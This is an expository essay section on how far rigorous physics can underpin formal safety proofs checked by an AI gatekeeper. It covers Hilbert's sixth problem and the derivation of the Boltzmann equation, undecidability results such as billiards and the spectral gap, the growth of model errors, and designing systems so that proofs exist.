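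An existence theorem for QCD would give a rigorous theory of quarks, and so of protons and neutrons, but it might not yield any numerical predictions. A proof that the lattice averages converge may not show how fine the lattice must be for an error below one per cent. Even if it does, the bound may be far too weak to use, as it was in Dyson and Lenard's first proof that matter is stable. Lattice simulations reproduce the proton's mass to within a few per cent or better, but their error margins are statistical estimates, not proven bounds. A proof about a nuclear reactor, like one about the tank, would be better based on measured reaction data.

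A safety proof for the chemical tank requires even less quantum field theory. The tank's chemistry follows from Schrödinger's equation for electrons and nuclei, to which QED adds small corrections. The best known, the Lamb shift, changes an energy level of hydrogen by about four millionths of an electronvolt, roughly a millionth of the energy that burning hydrogen releases per molecule of water. The proof can allow for corrections of that size, but the allowance must be based on experiment and perturbation theory, because nobody has derived one from an exact version of QED.

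## Theorems that derive one level of physics from another

Engineers usually describe machines with models of fluids, solids and circuits, and seldom calculate with the fundamental laws. A safety proof that starts from those laws therefore needs theorems that connect them to the engineers' models and limit the error at each step. Mathematicians have proved several such theorems. The best known, completed in 2025, derives the equations of fluid flow from Newton's laws for a gas of tiny colliding balls. However, its error bounds are far too weak for a real tank of air, and it doesn't cover liquids. Nobody has yet derived some everyday facts, such as the freezing of water, from more basic laws.

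### Hilbert's sixth problem

In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert proposed a list of problems, the sixth of which asked mathematicians to give physics the kind of axioms that geometry has, beginning with probability and mechanics. Andrey Kolmogorov provided axioms for probability in the 1930s. For mechanics, Hilbert cited the work of Ludwig Boltzmann, who had explained the behaviour of gases by the motion of their molecules but had not proved that the behaviour follows from the motion. Deng, Hani and Ma (2025), in *Hilbert's sixth problem*, quote Hilbert's request for a mathematical treatment of the limits that lead "from the atomistic view to the laws of motion of continua". A continuum is matter treated as if it filled space smoothly, as the Navier–Stokes equations treat a fluid.

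Boltzmann's work suggests a derivation in two stages. The first goes from Newton's laws, which describe the motion of every molecule, to the Boltzmann equation, which describes only the number of molecules at each place with each velocity. The second goes from the Boltzmann equation to the fluid equations, which describe only the density, velocity and temperature at each place.

### From colliding balls to the Boltzmann equation

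The simplest model of a gas consists of N identical hard balls of diameter ε in a box with sides of length 1. The balls move in straight lines and bounce off one another without losing energy. Let f(t, x, v) be the density of balls at time t with position x and velocity v. The Boltzmann equation is

∂f/∂t + v · ∇f = α ∫∫ (f′f₁′ − f f₁) ((v − v₁) · ω)₊ dω dv₁.

The left-hand side would be zero if the balls never met, because each would keep moving at the same velocity. The right-hand side describes the effect of collisions. The term f f₁ represents collisions in which a ball with velocity v hits one with velocity v₁ and leaves with a different velocity, which lowers f. The term f′f₁′ represents collisions from which one ball leaves with velocity v, which raises f. The direction ω is along the line between the two centres at contact, the factor containing it measures how fast the balls approach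 each other, and α sets the collision rate.

Multiplying f by f₁ is correct only if two balls about to collide are statistically independent, meaning the velocity of one gives no information about the velocity of the other. Boltzmann assumed this independence, but a derivation has to prove it.

Independence can be exact only in a limit, which the mathematician Harold Grad identified in 1958. While a ball travels a distance of 1, it hits every ball whose centre lies within ε of its path. That region is a tube with a volume of about πε², so it contains about πNε² centres. In the *Boltzmann–Grad limit*, N goes to infinity and ε goes to zero while α = Nε² stays constant, so each ball keeps colliding at the same rate. If the balls become ten times narrower, for example, there must be a hundred times as many. Each ball then has a thousandth of its former volume, so their total volume falls to a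 tenth, and in the limit it falls to zero.

In 1975 Oscar Lanford proved that f follows the Boltzmann equation in this limit if the balls start out independent, apart from not overlapping. But his proof covers only a fraction of the average time between a ball's collisions, which in air is less than a billionth of a second. This is because he wrote both the true density and Boltzmann's prediction as power series in time and matched them term by term, and the series converge only for short times. *Derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard-sphere dynamics* (Bodineau, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) points out that a standard way of solving the Boltzmann equation has a similar weakness. The method ignores the cancellation between balls gained and lost, so it does little better than it would on the equation f′ = f², whose solutions become infinite after a finite time.

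### Why repeated collisions matter

Two balls that have collided may meet again, either directly or after bouncing off others. They are then no longer independent, because both velocities depend on the earlier collision. Any particular recollision is unlikely, since a ball has to hit a target only about ε wide. But the number of possible sequences of collisions grows enormously with time, so many unlikely sequences might add up to a large effect.

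A deeper difficulty is that Newton's laws are reversible in time but the Boltzmann equation is not. If one reversed every velocity in a gas that had just spread out from a corner of a box, the gas would retrace its path and gather in the corner again. This cannot happen under the Boltzmann equation, because entropy, −∫ f log f, never decreases. Josef Loschmidt raised this objection in 1876. The answer is that the equation does not apply to the reversed gas, because its balls are not independent. Each is on course for the collisions that will undo the earlier ones.

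The Boltzmann equation therefore can't be a sound abstraction of Newton's laws, because it rules out some behaviour they allow. A derivation can at best show that such behaviour is very improbable when the starting state is random. The world models that Dalrymple and colleagues propose can include probabilities, but the distribution of the starting state is then an extra assumption that no sensor can check molecule by molecule.

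Deng, Hani and Ma removed Lanford's time limit, in 2024 for balls in unbounded space and in 2025 for balls in a periodic box, where a ball that leaves on one side re-enters on the opposite side. Deng received a Fields Medal in 2026, partly for this work. Kenig (2026), in *On particles and waves*, explains the method. The proof divides time into short layers. At the end of each layer, it expresses the joint density of any group of balls as a product, as if they were independent, plus corrections for balls that collisions have linked. For two balls,

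f₂(z₁, z₂) = f(z₁) f(z₂) + E(z₁, z₂),

where z₁ and z₂ stand for the position and velocity of each ball. The proof compares the product with the solution of the Boltzmann equation and traces only the correction E back into earlier layers. This avoids the divergence that results from expanding everything back to the start.

Deng, Hani and Ma keep a record of the collisions that produced each correction, because proving that E is small at the end of one layer is not enough to begin the next. In a gas with all its velocities reversed, E is just as small, yet the Boltzmann equation fails. They represent each record as a diagram and count the diagrams. Allowing ρ recollisions multiplies the number of diagrams by at most about |log ε|^(Cρ), but it multiplies the probability of each by ε^(γρ), where C and γ are positive constants. A power of ε shrinks faster than any power of |log ε| grows, so the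 total effect of recollisions vanishes in the limit.

The factor ε^(γρ) was the hardest part to prove, because some recollisions do not make a sequence of collisions any less likely. Three balls that stay close together may bounce off one another many times, and once the first recollision has fixed their paths, the later ones follow automatically. In unbounded space, an earlier theorem limits how many times a given number of balls can collide before they fly apart. There is no such limit in a periodic box, so the 2025 paper needed a new argument to show that these clusters are rare.

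### From the Boltzmann equation to a fluid

Frequent collisions quickly bring the velocities at each place close to a bell curve, which depends only on the local density, average velocity and temperature. As α goes to infinity, these three quantities obey the equations of fluid flow. Mathematicians had already proved this for smooth flows, but they could not connect it to Newton's laws, because Lanford's theorem covers only a period too short for most balls to collide even once, while each ball collides more often in any fixed period as α grows.

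Deng, Hani and Ma joined the two stages and derived two sets of fluid equations. The compressible Euler equations describe gas flow without friction. The incompressible Navier–Stokes equations, together with an equation for heat flow, describe a gas close to equilibrium that flows at about δ = 1/α times the speed of its molecules. In the Navier–Stokes case, the error is of order δ^(3/2) and the flow is of order δ, so the relative error is about √δ. The viscosity follows from the collisions and does not have to be measured.

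Both results assume that the fluid equations have a smooth solution for the whole period, so neither applies after a shock wave or a blowup forms.

### How far the theorem reaches

The Boltzmann–Grad limit assumes that molecules take up almost no space. One can test this by multiplying the number of molecules per unit volume, n, by the cube of their diameter, d. For air at ordinary pressure, nd³ is between 0.001 and 0.002, depending on the diameter one assigns to the molecules. For water it is about 0.7, half the value for balls packed as tightly as possible. The theorem describes the limit as nd³ tends to zero, so it might be a good approximation for air but not for water.

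Even in air, a finite density has effects that disappear in the limit. The limiting gas obeys the ideal gas law, but balls of a definite size keep one another out of part of the space, which raises the pressure by a fraction of about (2π/3)nd³. For balls the size of air molecules, this is about 0.3 per cent at 1 bar and 2 per cent at 8 bar. If the ideal gas law predicts 8 bar in the chemical tank, the pressure of such a gas would be about 8.17 bar. The difference hardly matters when the safety limit is 10 bar, but a proof would still need a bound on it.

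Deng, Hani and Ma do provide an error bound for the step from Newton to Boltzmann. If f₁ is the true density of balls and f is the solution of the Boltzmann equation, then

∫∫ |f₁ − f| dx dv ≤ ε^θ

for some positive constant θ. The bound holds if α × A × t is much smaller than √(log|log ε|). Here A limits the size of the solution, t is the duration, measured in the time a typical molecule would take to cross the box if nothing were in its way, and any factor below 1 counts as 1.

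For air in a box one metre wide, the square root is about 1.75, while α alone is about 3 million. The exact condition involves an unspecified constant. If that constant is close to 1, the theorem covers air only in boxes narrower than about 0.4 micrometres, smaller than most bacteria, and only for about a nanosecond.

The theorem also leaves θ unspecified. Kenig reports a conjecture that the best possible value is just below 1, which would make the error for air in the one-metre box less than a billionth. But Bodineau and colleagues quote an estimate from the 2024 proof with the exponent 1/243. If θ were that small, the bound would be 0.91, on a scale where 2 means the two densities do not overlap. These weaknesses come from the method of proof. In experiments, the Boltzmann equation predicts the viscosity of real gases well.

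*Comment on "Hilbert's Sixth Problem"* (2025) argues that the derivation produces a rescaled gas and not a true fluid, so Hilbert's problem remains open. This is right about liquids but less fair to Deng, Hani and Ma, who claim to have completed only the route through Boltzmann's theory, which Hilbert himself suggested. Bodineau and colleagues agree that the direct route from Newton's laws to the equations of dense fluids is "far from being understood". Mathematicians have completed the direct route only for models that add random molecular motion to Newton's laws.

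### Forces between real molecules

Real molecules don't behave exactly like hard balls. Deng, Jiang and Wu (2026), in *Long time derivation of the Boltzmann equation from dynamics of short-range potentials*, extended the long-time result to particles that repel one another smoothly within a short distance. Collisions between such particles take time, so a third particle can join before a collision ends. There is also no known limit on how many times a few particles can collide, even in unbounded space. Deng, Jiang and Wu treat a cluster with too many collisions as a single event and record in detail only how it begins and ends.

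A month earlier, on 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a proof for three dimensions that also allows particles to attract one another. Deng, Jiang and Wu point out that this proof establishes convergence without a rate. It therefore gives no error bound for a gas with a finite number of molecules. Their own theorem again has an error of at most ε^θ. Molecules attract one another weakly at every distance, and early in 2026 Bodineau and colleagues described the case of forces with unlimited range as "fully open".

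A gatekeeper could use such a derivation only if it were machine-checked. OpenAI announced a large batch of results in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* on the same day as its Boltzmann proof. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted 372 results in the batch, 42 per cent of which came with a complete Lean proof.

### Links that mathematicians have proved

The *thermodynamic limit* justifies treating a large piece of matter as having a definite pressure and energy density. Around 1970 Joel Lebowitz and Elliott Lieb proved that, for electrons and nuclei with no overall charge, the free energy per unit volume approaches a limit as the sample grows. The limit depends on temperature and density but not on the container's shape. The proof relies on the stability of matter. For the chemical tank, the theorem guarantees that pressure is a function of temperature and density,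 but engineers still have to measure that function.

The *Born–Oppenheimer approximation* connects Schrödinger's equation to chemistry. Nuclei are thousands of times heavier than electrons, so chemists assume that the electrons adjust instantly whenever the nuclei move. The electrons' energy then acts as a potential energy for the nuclei. In 2001 Herbert Spohn and Stefan Teufel proved that the error is at most a constant times √(m/M), where m is the mass of an electron and M the mass of a nucleus. The square root is about 1/43 for hydrogen and 1/171 for oxygen. The theorem requires a gap between the electrons' energy level and the next one. In many reactions set off by light, the gap closes and the approximation fails.

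*Mean-field limits* apply when each particle feels a weak force from a great many others, as in a plasma or a galaxy, and replace those forces with their average. In the 1970s Roland Dobrushin and others proved that if the force varies smoothly with distance, the error grows no faster than e^(Ct) over time t, where one can calculate C from how sharply the force varies. This is much closer to what a safety proof needs than the bounds for the Boltzmann equation, because it holds for every starting state and every number of particles. Electricity and gravity are harder because their forces become infinite at zero distance. Dustin Lazarovici and Peter Pickl published a derivation for both in 2017, but it weakens the force at very short distances, by less and less as the number of particles grows.

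Circuit theory drops the parts of Maxwell's equations that describe waves. This approximation is accurate if the circuit is much smaller than the wavelength, which is 6,000 kilometres for mains electricity at 50 cycles per second. In 2000 Habib Ammari, Annalisa Buffa and Jean-Claude Nédélec proved that the full equations approach a similarly simplified version as the frequency falls. The resistance of each component still comes from measurement.

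### Crystals, heat flow and ice

In most solids, the atoms form a repeating pattern. X-rays reveal these patterns, but nobody has proved that realistic forces between atoms produce them, even at absolute zero. Mathematicians have proofs in one dimension and, for some forces, in two. *Why does matter crystallise?* (Duda, 2026), a working paper from late November, describes the problem as still open in three dimensions with realistic forces.

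Mathematicians have made progress on simpler models. *Unified criteria for crystallization in hard-core lattice systems* (2026) covers particles that sit on a grid and cannot overlap. It proves that if the particles are under enough pressure to crowd together, any given region will very probably match one of a few perfect patterns. *A general framework for crystallization in maximal hard-core models* (2026) adds conditions under which one can calculate how much pressure is enough. But the grid already provides much of the order that a theorem about real atoms would have to derive.

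Engineers use the theory of elasticity to calculate how a solid bends. The theory can be derived from a model of atoms joined by springs if we assume that the atoms start in a crystal and that each atom moves along with the material around it. In 2002 Gero Friesecke and Florian Theil proved that the atoms in a square lattice of springs do move this way for some spring strengths and lengths but not for others.

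Fourier's law states that heat flows through a material in proportion to the temperature gradient, J = −κ dT/dx, where κ is the conductivity. Deng, Hani and Ma derived it for a dilute gas as part of a larger result, but no one has proved it for solids. In 1967 Zoltan Rieder, Lebowitz and Lieb studied a chain of masses joined by perfect springs, with one end hot and the other cold. Doubling the length of a real rod halves the flow of heat, but in their chain the flow hardly depended on the length. A derivation therefore has to include imperfections in the springs, which make the equations much harder to analyse. Mathematicians have derived the law for chains with added random kicks, which are not part of Newton's laws.

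Freezing is even harder to derive. The thermodynamic limit guarantees that water has a well-defined free energy, and freezing would appear as a kink in the graph of free energy against temperature at constant pressure. Nobody has proved that the kink exists, let alone that it occurs at 0°C. Water expands by about 9 per cent when it freezes and can burst a pipe, so a safety proof for a chemical plant in a cold climate needs the freezing point and would have to take it from measurements.

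### Known laws and provable consequences

A 2024 online essay argued that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules on which to base a safety proof. Omohundro disagreed, citing physicist Sean Carroll's *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*, which argues that the Standard Model and general relativity together account for everything in ordinary experience. These theories might fail near black holes and neutron stars, in the early universe, or at energies above about 10¹¹ electronvolts, but a chemical bond involves less than 10 electronvolts. Omohundro concluded that people already have a complete formal understanding of the fundamental laws, and added that experiments and formal arguments connect engineers' models to those laws.

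Oliver Habryka, who runs the non-profit Lightcone Infrastructure, replied that physicists have no general method for getting from one level of physics to the next. They make different approximations for optical fibres, friction and semiconductors, and often choose an approximation by measuring what happens at the higher level. Engineers then build in large margins to cover whatever the approximation misses. He argued, for example, that someone who understood quantum field theory but had never seen water freeze could not predict the forms that ice takes under pressure.

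Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, answered that physicists understand what they lose at each step. For instance, they know without simulating it that gravity between molecules has no noticeable effect on the freezing point of water. Anyone who doubts an approximation can do a more accurate calculation and compare. He expects that a computer with unlimited power, running the Standard Model with no numbers adjusted to fit, would get the freezing point right.

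Habryka's objection raises the suspicion that physicists adjust their approximations until they get the answer they already know. Byrnes's counterexample was density functional theory, a standard method for calculating the properties of materials. For decades it underestimated the band gap of semiconductors, the energy an electron needs to break free and carry a current, even though everyone in the field knew the correct values.

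Much of the disagreement disappears if one distinguishes knowing the laws of everyday matter from proving what those laws imply for a particular machine. The evidence that physicists know the laws is strong. Habryka objected that nobody would notice a conflict between the Standard Model and turbulence, because nobody can calculate what the Standard Model predicts about turbulence. But as Byrnes argued, it is hard to devise a new force that would change how trillions of atoms behave together without also affecting measurements of single atoms. For helium, those measurements agree with theory to within a few parts per million.

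Habryka is right that provable consequences are much scarcer. Carroll doesn't claim otherwise, since his argument is about which experiments could contradict the theory. Byrnes said he probably agreed with Habryka about formal verification. Most of the steps Byrnes described are expert estimates, not theorems. At the time of the exchange, simulations of quarks could handle about two protons or neutrons. An oxygen nucleus has sixteen, so physicists switch to a simpler model of the nucleus. They use perturbation theory to estimate what Schrödinger's equation leaves out, and approximate simulations to get from that equation to liquid water. The chain also begins with the Standard Model, which still lacks an existence proof.

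A world model at Level 4 of Dalrymple and colleagues' ranking would need a theorem with an error bound at each of these steps. Level 3 needs only the kind of expert judgement Byrnes described. Omohundro's own bridge example fits Level 3. He proposed writing engineers' design rules in Lean and having an AI prove that its design follows them. Such a proof can use the measured strength of steel, so nobody has to derive it from quarks and electrons.

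## What stays out of reach when the equations are rigorous

A theory can have exact definitions and well-posed equations and still leave a safety question unanswered. In some physical models, no algorithm can always predict what the system will eventually do. In others, an algorithm exists but would take far too long. Small errors in a model can grow until its predictions are worthless, and some proofs would need measurements that nobody can make. The impossibility theorems assume unlimited time, size or precision, so they rarely affect a proof about one machine over one hour. Growing errors and missing data cause more trouble, especially when the proof concerns something nobody designed, such as the human body.

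### Billiard tables that compute

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Running the program settles the question if it stops, but a program still running after a year might stop the next day or never. Computer scientists call a yes-or-no problem *undecidable* if no algorithm gives the right answer in every case.

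Turing's proof used an idealized computer, the Turing machine, which has a finite number of internal states and reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one cell at a time. To extend his result to physics, one designs a physical system whose state represents the machine and its tape, and whose laws of motion carry out the program step by step. The system enters a particular region if and only if the program stops. An algorithm that could always predict whether the system enters that region could also determine whether any program stops, which Turing proved no algorithm can do.

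*Two-Dimensional Billiards Are Turing Complete* (Miranda and Ramos, 2025) shows that a single point-sized ball bouncing between fixed walls on a flat table can simulate any Turing machine. The ball's position across a corridor is a number between 0 and 1, and its digits in base three record the symbols on the tape. Curved walls shift the ball when the machine moves along the tape. To read a cell, the ball hits one of many short, slanted walls, which send it left for a 0 and right for a 1. So no algorithm can always tell whether the ball will reach a given region, or whether it will ever repeat its path.

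The walls need infinitely fine detail. The pieces that read the cell k places from the start are 3^(−(3k+2)) times as wide as the corridor. In a corridor one metre wide, the pieces for the cell seven places from the start would be about 10⁻¹¹ metres wide, narrower than an atom. A real table could therefore use only about 13 cells, six on each side of the starting cell. A computer with so little memory has a limited number of configurations, so we can find out whether it stops by running it until it stops or repeats a configuration.

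Much simpler systems have the same property. A *hybrid system* combines continuous motion with abrupt switches, such as the chemical tank with a thermostat. *Hybrid Automata for Formal Modeling and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2015) describes a result by Asarin, Maler and Pnueli about systems that move at a constant velocity within each of a few flat-sided regions and change velocity only at the borders. With three or more variables, no algorithm can always decide whether one state in such a system leads to another. The walls are simple here, but the variables need unlimited precision because their digits store the tape.

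### Fluids that compute

Tao suggested that a fluid might be programmed to build a smaller, faster copy of itself, over and over, until it blew up. His suggestion led mathematicians to look for a computer made of fluid, though the blowup proofs of 2026 did not need one. In *Constructing Turing complete Euler flows in dimension 3*, Cardona, Miranda and colleagues (2020) found a steady flow of a frictionless fluid that can simulate any Turing machine. The velocity at each point never changes, but a speck of dust carried along by the fluid traces out the computation, so no algorithm can always decide where the speck will go.

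This flow exists on a three-dimensional sphere, a curved space with distances chosen to suit the flow. *Towards a Fluid computer* (2024) reviews a version in ordinary flat space, but that flow has infinite energy and so does not describe a physical fluid. The flow on the sphere is also limited to a finite number of computational steps if the fluid has viscosity, according to *From Navier-Stokes millennium-prize problem to soft matter computing* (2022).

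Dyhr, González-Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Turing complete Navier-Stokes steady states via cosymplectic geometry*, avoided friction by using flows for which the viscous term in the Navier–Stokes equations is exactly zero. Their flows also need specially shaped curved spaces, so the result does not apply to water in a tank. They note that small disturbances can still spoil the computation, and they leave open whether viscous flows that change over time can compute.

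### The spectral gap

The best-known undecidable problem in physics concerns the *spectral gap*, the difference between a quantum system's lowest energy and its next lowest. The mass gap of Yang–Mills theory is one example. *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf, 2015) considers a square grid of identical particles that interact only with their nearest neighbours, in the same way everywhere. It proves that no algorithm can determine, for every such system, whether the gap stays above some fixed positive value as the grid grows without limit.

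A system in its lowest-energy state, or *ground state*, doesn't change, so the computation cannot unfold over time as it does on the billiard table. The proof instead uses an idea of Richard Feynman's and puts the whole history of the computation into one state,

(1/√T) Σ |t⟩|ψ_t⟩,

where the sum runs over the T steps and ψ_t describes the computer at step t. The program's input enters through the digits of a number that sets the strength of an interaction. Another interaction adds a little energy if the program reaches its stopping state.

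That added energy shrinks as the computation gets longer, so on a large grid it would vanish. Cubitt and his co-authors therefore added a layer of interactions that forces the particles into a pattern of squares of ever larger sizes. A copy of the computation sits along one edge of each square. The number of squares big enough for the program to finish grows with the area of the grid, so the small energies add up. Finally, they coupled all this to a standard system that has no gap. The combined system has a gap of at least 1 if the program stops and no gap if it never stops.

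The theorem also implies that, whatever consistent axioms mathematicians adopt, there are particular interactions for which those axioms can neither prove nor disprove that the gap exists. Cubitt and colleagues could not identify such a case, and their result does not suggest that the Yang–Mills mass gap is one. They describe their models as "highly artificial", and each particle in them needs an enormous number of possible states.

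In these models, a grid may look gapless up to some size and then suddenly have a gap of 1, and no algorithm can always compute the size at which this happens. Physicists usually study small systems and extrapolate, which can mislead them in real problems too. *The bulk spectral gap is certifiable from above but uncomputable from below* (Xu, Schötz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a magnet whose atoms form a pattern of triangles and hexagons. Large simulations first indicated a gap, later ones showed signs that there is none, and the question is still open.

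Xu and colleagues also studied infinite systems directly, without edges. They found an algorithm that gives ever tighter upper bounds on the gap, and proved that no algorithm can do the same for lower bounds in general. A safety proof that relied on a material having a gap would need a lower bound.

The undecidability may depend on perfect tuning. In *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D*, Castilla-Castellano and Lucia (2026) took a later version of the theorem, about particles in a line, and added one more term to the energy of each particle. The question becomes decidable however weak that term is. The original construction depends on two energies cancelling exactly, which leaves a remainder that shrinks extremely fast as the computation gets longer. The new term outweighs that remainder beyond a certain length, so checking chains up to that length is enough.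 Castilla-Castellano and Lucia doubt that anything so simple would work on the square grid, where the pattern is much more rigid.

### What undecidability means for one machine

The Hamiltonian of a grid with a finite number of particles is a finite matrix, so a computer can calculate its spectral gap to any desired accuracy, given enough time. The same is true of the ball's position on the billiard table after one hour. Undecidability arises only for an infinite family of questions, usually about what happens over unlimited time or in a system of unlimited size.

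A gatekeeper faces infinitely many possible actions, because an AI may propose anything, including running any program. If the gatekeeper had to determine on its own which actions are safe, it would sometimes fail. But it only has to check the proof that the AI supplies, and checking always ends. Some safe actions have no proof, however, so the gatekeeper will reject them.

Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees a proof of any statement that is true in *every* structure satisfying the axioms. Some programs run forever even though this can't be proved from the axioms, because the axioms also permit nonstandard structures in which those programs stop. Omohundro's argument that the theorem guarantees a proof of any safety property that really holds is therefore too strong. He is right that a proof exists for a finite, exactly specified machine over a fixed period, though it may be too long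 to write down.

### Systems that are safe by a margin

A slight disturbance stops both the billiard table and the quantum chain from computing. *Measuring robustness of dynamical systems* (2023) generalizes this by showing that reachability is decidable for *robust* systems. A system is robust if any target it cannot reach remains unreachable when a small enough error disturbs every step.

The argument uses two searches, run in parallel. The first simulates the system and stops if it reaches the target. The second computes every state the system could reach if each step had an error of up to 1/2, then repeats the computation with 1/4, 1/8, and so on. It stops if the target lies outside the reachable states. In a bounded region, each of these computations is finite, because the allowed error makes it possible to replace continuous space with a fine enough grid. If the system is robust, one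 of the searches must eventually stop.

This suits safety proofs well, because engineers would not call a tank safe if its pressure stayed below 10 bar only when the tank matched the model exactly.

The definition of robustness matters, however. *A Survey on Continuous Time Computations* (2009) reports that the main questions about hybrid systems remained undecidable under Henzinger and Raskin's definition, which requires a system that allows one trajectory to allow all those close enough to it. Randomness doesn't always help either. *Decisiveness of Stochastic Systems and its Application to Hybrid Models* (2020) proves that, for simple hybrid systems with random delays, no algorithm can always estimate the probability of reaching a target, even to within 0.49.

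*Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability* (Abou El Wafa and Platzer, 2026) builds robustness into the language used to state claims. Roughly, conclusions must use strict inequalities, such as x > 0, and assumptions must use weak ones, such as x ≥ 0. A controller may test whether a reading lies within 0.1 of a value, but not whether it equals that value exactly, which no sensor could establish. The paper proves that a computer can find a proof of every true claim in this language that a hybrid system can reach a goal.

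Safety usually means never reaching a bad state, which the theorem does not cover in general. But if a machine has no unpredictable inputs, one can restate safety over a fixed period as reaching a goal. For example, the tank is safe for an hour if it can reach the end of that hour with its pressure below 10 bar throughout.

### The cost of computing an answer

A decidable question can still be impractical to answer. *PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems* (Blanc, 2026) studies systems that tolerate errors of about 2^(−q(n)), where n measures how many digits it takes to write down the start and the target, and q is a polynomial. Under some further conditions, deciding reachability for these systems is *PSPACE-complete*. This means that the problem can be solved with an amount of memory that is polynomial in n, and that it is at least as hard as every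 other problem that can be solved this way. Every known method for such problems has a worst-case running time that grows faster than any power of n.

Finding the ground state of many quantum particles is hard in a similar way. Describing n particles with two states each takes 2ⁿ numbers, which for 300 particles is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Alexei Kitaev proved around 1999 that even estimating the lowest energy is *QMA-complete*. QMA contains the yes-or-no problems for which a quantum computer can quickly check a "yes", given a suitable quantum state as evidence. Kitaev's problem is at least as hard as any of them. Others later proved the same for particles on a square grid, and even in a line. Researchers therefore don't expect any computer, quantum or otherwise, to find ground states quickly in every case.

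These are worst cases, and many real materials are easier. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia point out that fast algorithms exist for lines of particles with a spectral gap. A material whose ground state is too hard for any computer to find would probably not settle into it either. It would get stuck in another state as it cooled, as glass does, so the ground state would be a poor guide to its behavior.

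This hardness limits proof-carrying systems. A safety proof about a reaction might need a cap on the energy it can release, which means proving that the lowest energy is not below some value. One quantum state is enough to show that an energy is attainable, but nothing so simple shows that no lower energy exists. If every true lower bound on energy had a short proof, so would every true statement that a set of logical constraints has no solution, which complexity theorists consider very unlikely. A more capable AI would not solve this problem, because the difficulty is the length of the proof rather than the search for it.

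### How errors grow

Model errors can defeat a proof even when the computation is easy. Let y(t) be the position that a model predicts, with y′ = f(y), and let x(t) be the true position. Suppose that the true velocity never differs from the model's by more than d, so |x′ − f(x)| ≤ d, and that f has Lipschitz constant L. If g(t) is the distance between x and y, then

g′ ≤ |x′ − f(x)| + |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ d + Lg.

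Subtracting Lg from both sides and multiplying by e^(−Lt) gives

(g e^(−Lt))′ ≤ d e^(−Lt).

If the prediction starts from the true position, g(0) is zero, and integrating from 0 to t gives

g(t) ≤ (d/L)(e^(Lt) − 1).

If d is 0.01 metres per second and L is 1 per second, a drone's position is uncertain by up to 0.19 metres after 3 seconds and up to about 220 metres after 10. Halving d with a better model gives only about 0.7 seconds more before the uncertainty reaches a given size. To keep the uncertainty after 10 seconds down to 0.19 metres, the model would have to predict the velocity to within 9 micrometres per second.

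Measuring again is much more effective. If the drone measures its position to within a centimetre every tenth of a second, the formula, with an extra term for the sensor's error, bounds the uncertainty at about 1.2 centimetres for as long as the sensor works.

The bound also describes the worst case, and many systems do far better. Omohundro gives the example of a weight on a spring, which obeys m x″ = −kx. Its total energy E = ½mv² + ½kx² never changes, so the weight can never be further than √(2E/k) from the centre. Proving this doesn't require simulating the motion. But the proof assumes the model includes every force. A tiny push that the model leaves out, repeated at the spring's own frequency, adds energy with every swing, and the swings grow without limit. If the spring has friction, a small push can cause only a small swing, so the weight's distance from the centre is again permanently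 limited.

In a chaotic system, tiny errors grow exponentially. When two air molecules collide, a small error in their positions grows by a factor of several hundred by the next collision. If molecules were perfect hard balls, an error of 10⁻³⁵ metres would grow larger than a molecule after about ten collisions, which take less than two billionths of a second. Yet the pressure in a tank of air barely depends on where any one molecule is. Chaos therefore rules out a proof only if the specification depends on details that chaos makes unpredictable, such as the path of a storm over the next month, rather than on averages such as the pressure of a gas.

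### Data that nobody can collect

Much of Andrew Dickson's 2024 essay, which started the argument between Omohundro, Habryka and Byrnes, is about data. He argues that even with perfect physical laws, a proof about the world needs a starting state, and that nobody can measure one for the most serious threats.

Dickson's main example is a machine that makes DNA and must first prove each sequence harmless. He thinks the only way to predict precisely what a new virus would do is to simulate the virus and a human body together for years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a cell with about two billion atoms. They had to choose an unusually simple kind of cell, and a human body has around 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need the body's starting state. In 2024, Google scientists finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain.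 The map took years and filled 1,400 terabytes, so a whole brain at the same detail would fill about 1.4 billion terabytes.

Dickson is right that nobody will run such a simulation soon, but the spring example shows that a proof doesn't always need one. In biology, nobody has found a counterpart to the spring's conserved energy, a simple quantity that one could measure in a DNA sequence to rule out harm to a person. Without one, Dickson's conclusion holds, although the lack of a simulation isn't enough to establish it.

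He also asks how a buyer would know that a physical machine matches the one described in the proof. It might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden circuit. Checking would take detailed plans, a thorough inspection, and probably repeat inspections, so such a proof would be far harder to verify than an ordinary mathematical one.

Another participant in the discussion raised a problem that better data would not solve. One can prove that a program behaves as its author intended, even under attack. It is much harder to prove that the program does no harm elsewhere. A series of ordinary requests from it could, for example, trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database. In the theorem that a gatekeeper requires, H would have to contain every harmful history of every system the program can affect, and M would have to describe all those systems, including their bugs. The participant added that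 the task is even harder for living things, because nobody has their source code.

### Designing systems so that proofs exist

Omohundro agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but drew a different conclusion. Critics often cite Turing's theorem as an argument against verifying software. He replied that "we don't need to verify general software", because engineers can design systems with the proof in mind. A program always stops if every loop has a fixed maximum number of iterations. If a program has to search for something that may not exist, its author can add a time limit and a safe fallback.

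This almost completely removes the obstacle posed by the undecidability results, and it works for hardware too. Suppose the chemical tank has a relief valve that opens at 9 bar and can release gas faster than the reaction can produce it. If the valve opens quickly enough, the pressure stays below 10 bar whatever the turbulence in the liquid or the order in which molecules react. The proof needs a measured limit on the rate of gas production and a reliable valve, but not a smooth solution of the Navier–Stokes equations or the ground state of any system.

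Engineers can also design a system so that the proof doesn't depend on a question nobody can answer. Omohundro proposed that the hardware in DNA machines should make only sequences digitally signed by an authority that has judged them safe. The theorem would then be about electronics and cryptography. The authority would still have to judge the biology, and it could be wrong. This is more realistic than the plan he and Tegmark published in 2023, in which the design software needed a proof that a virus was safe for humans.

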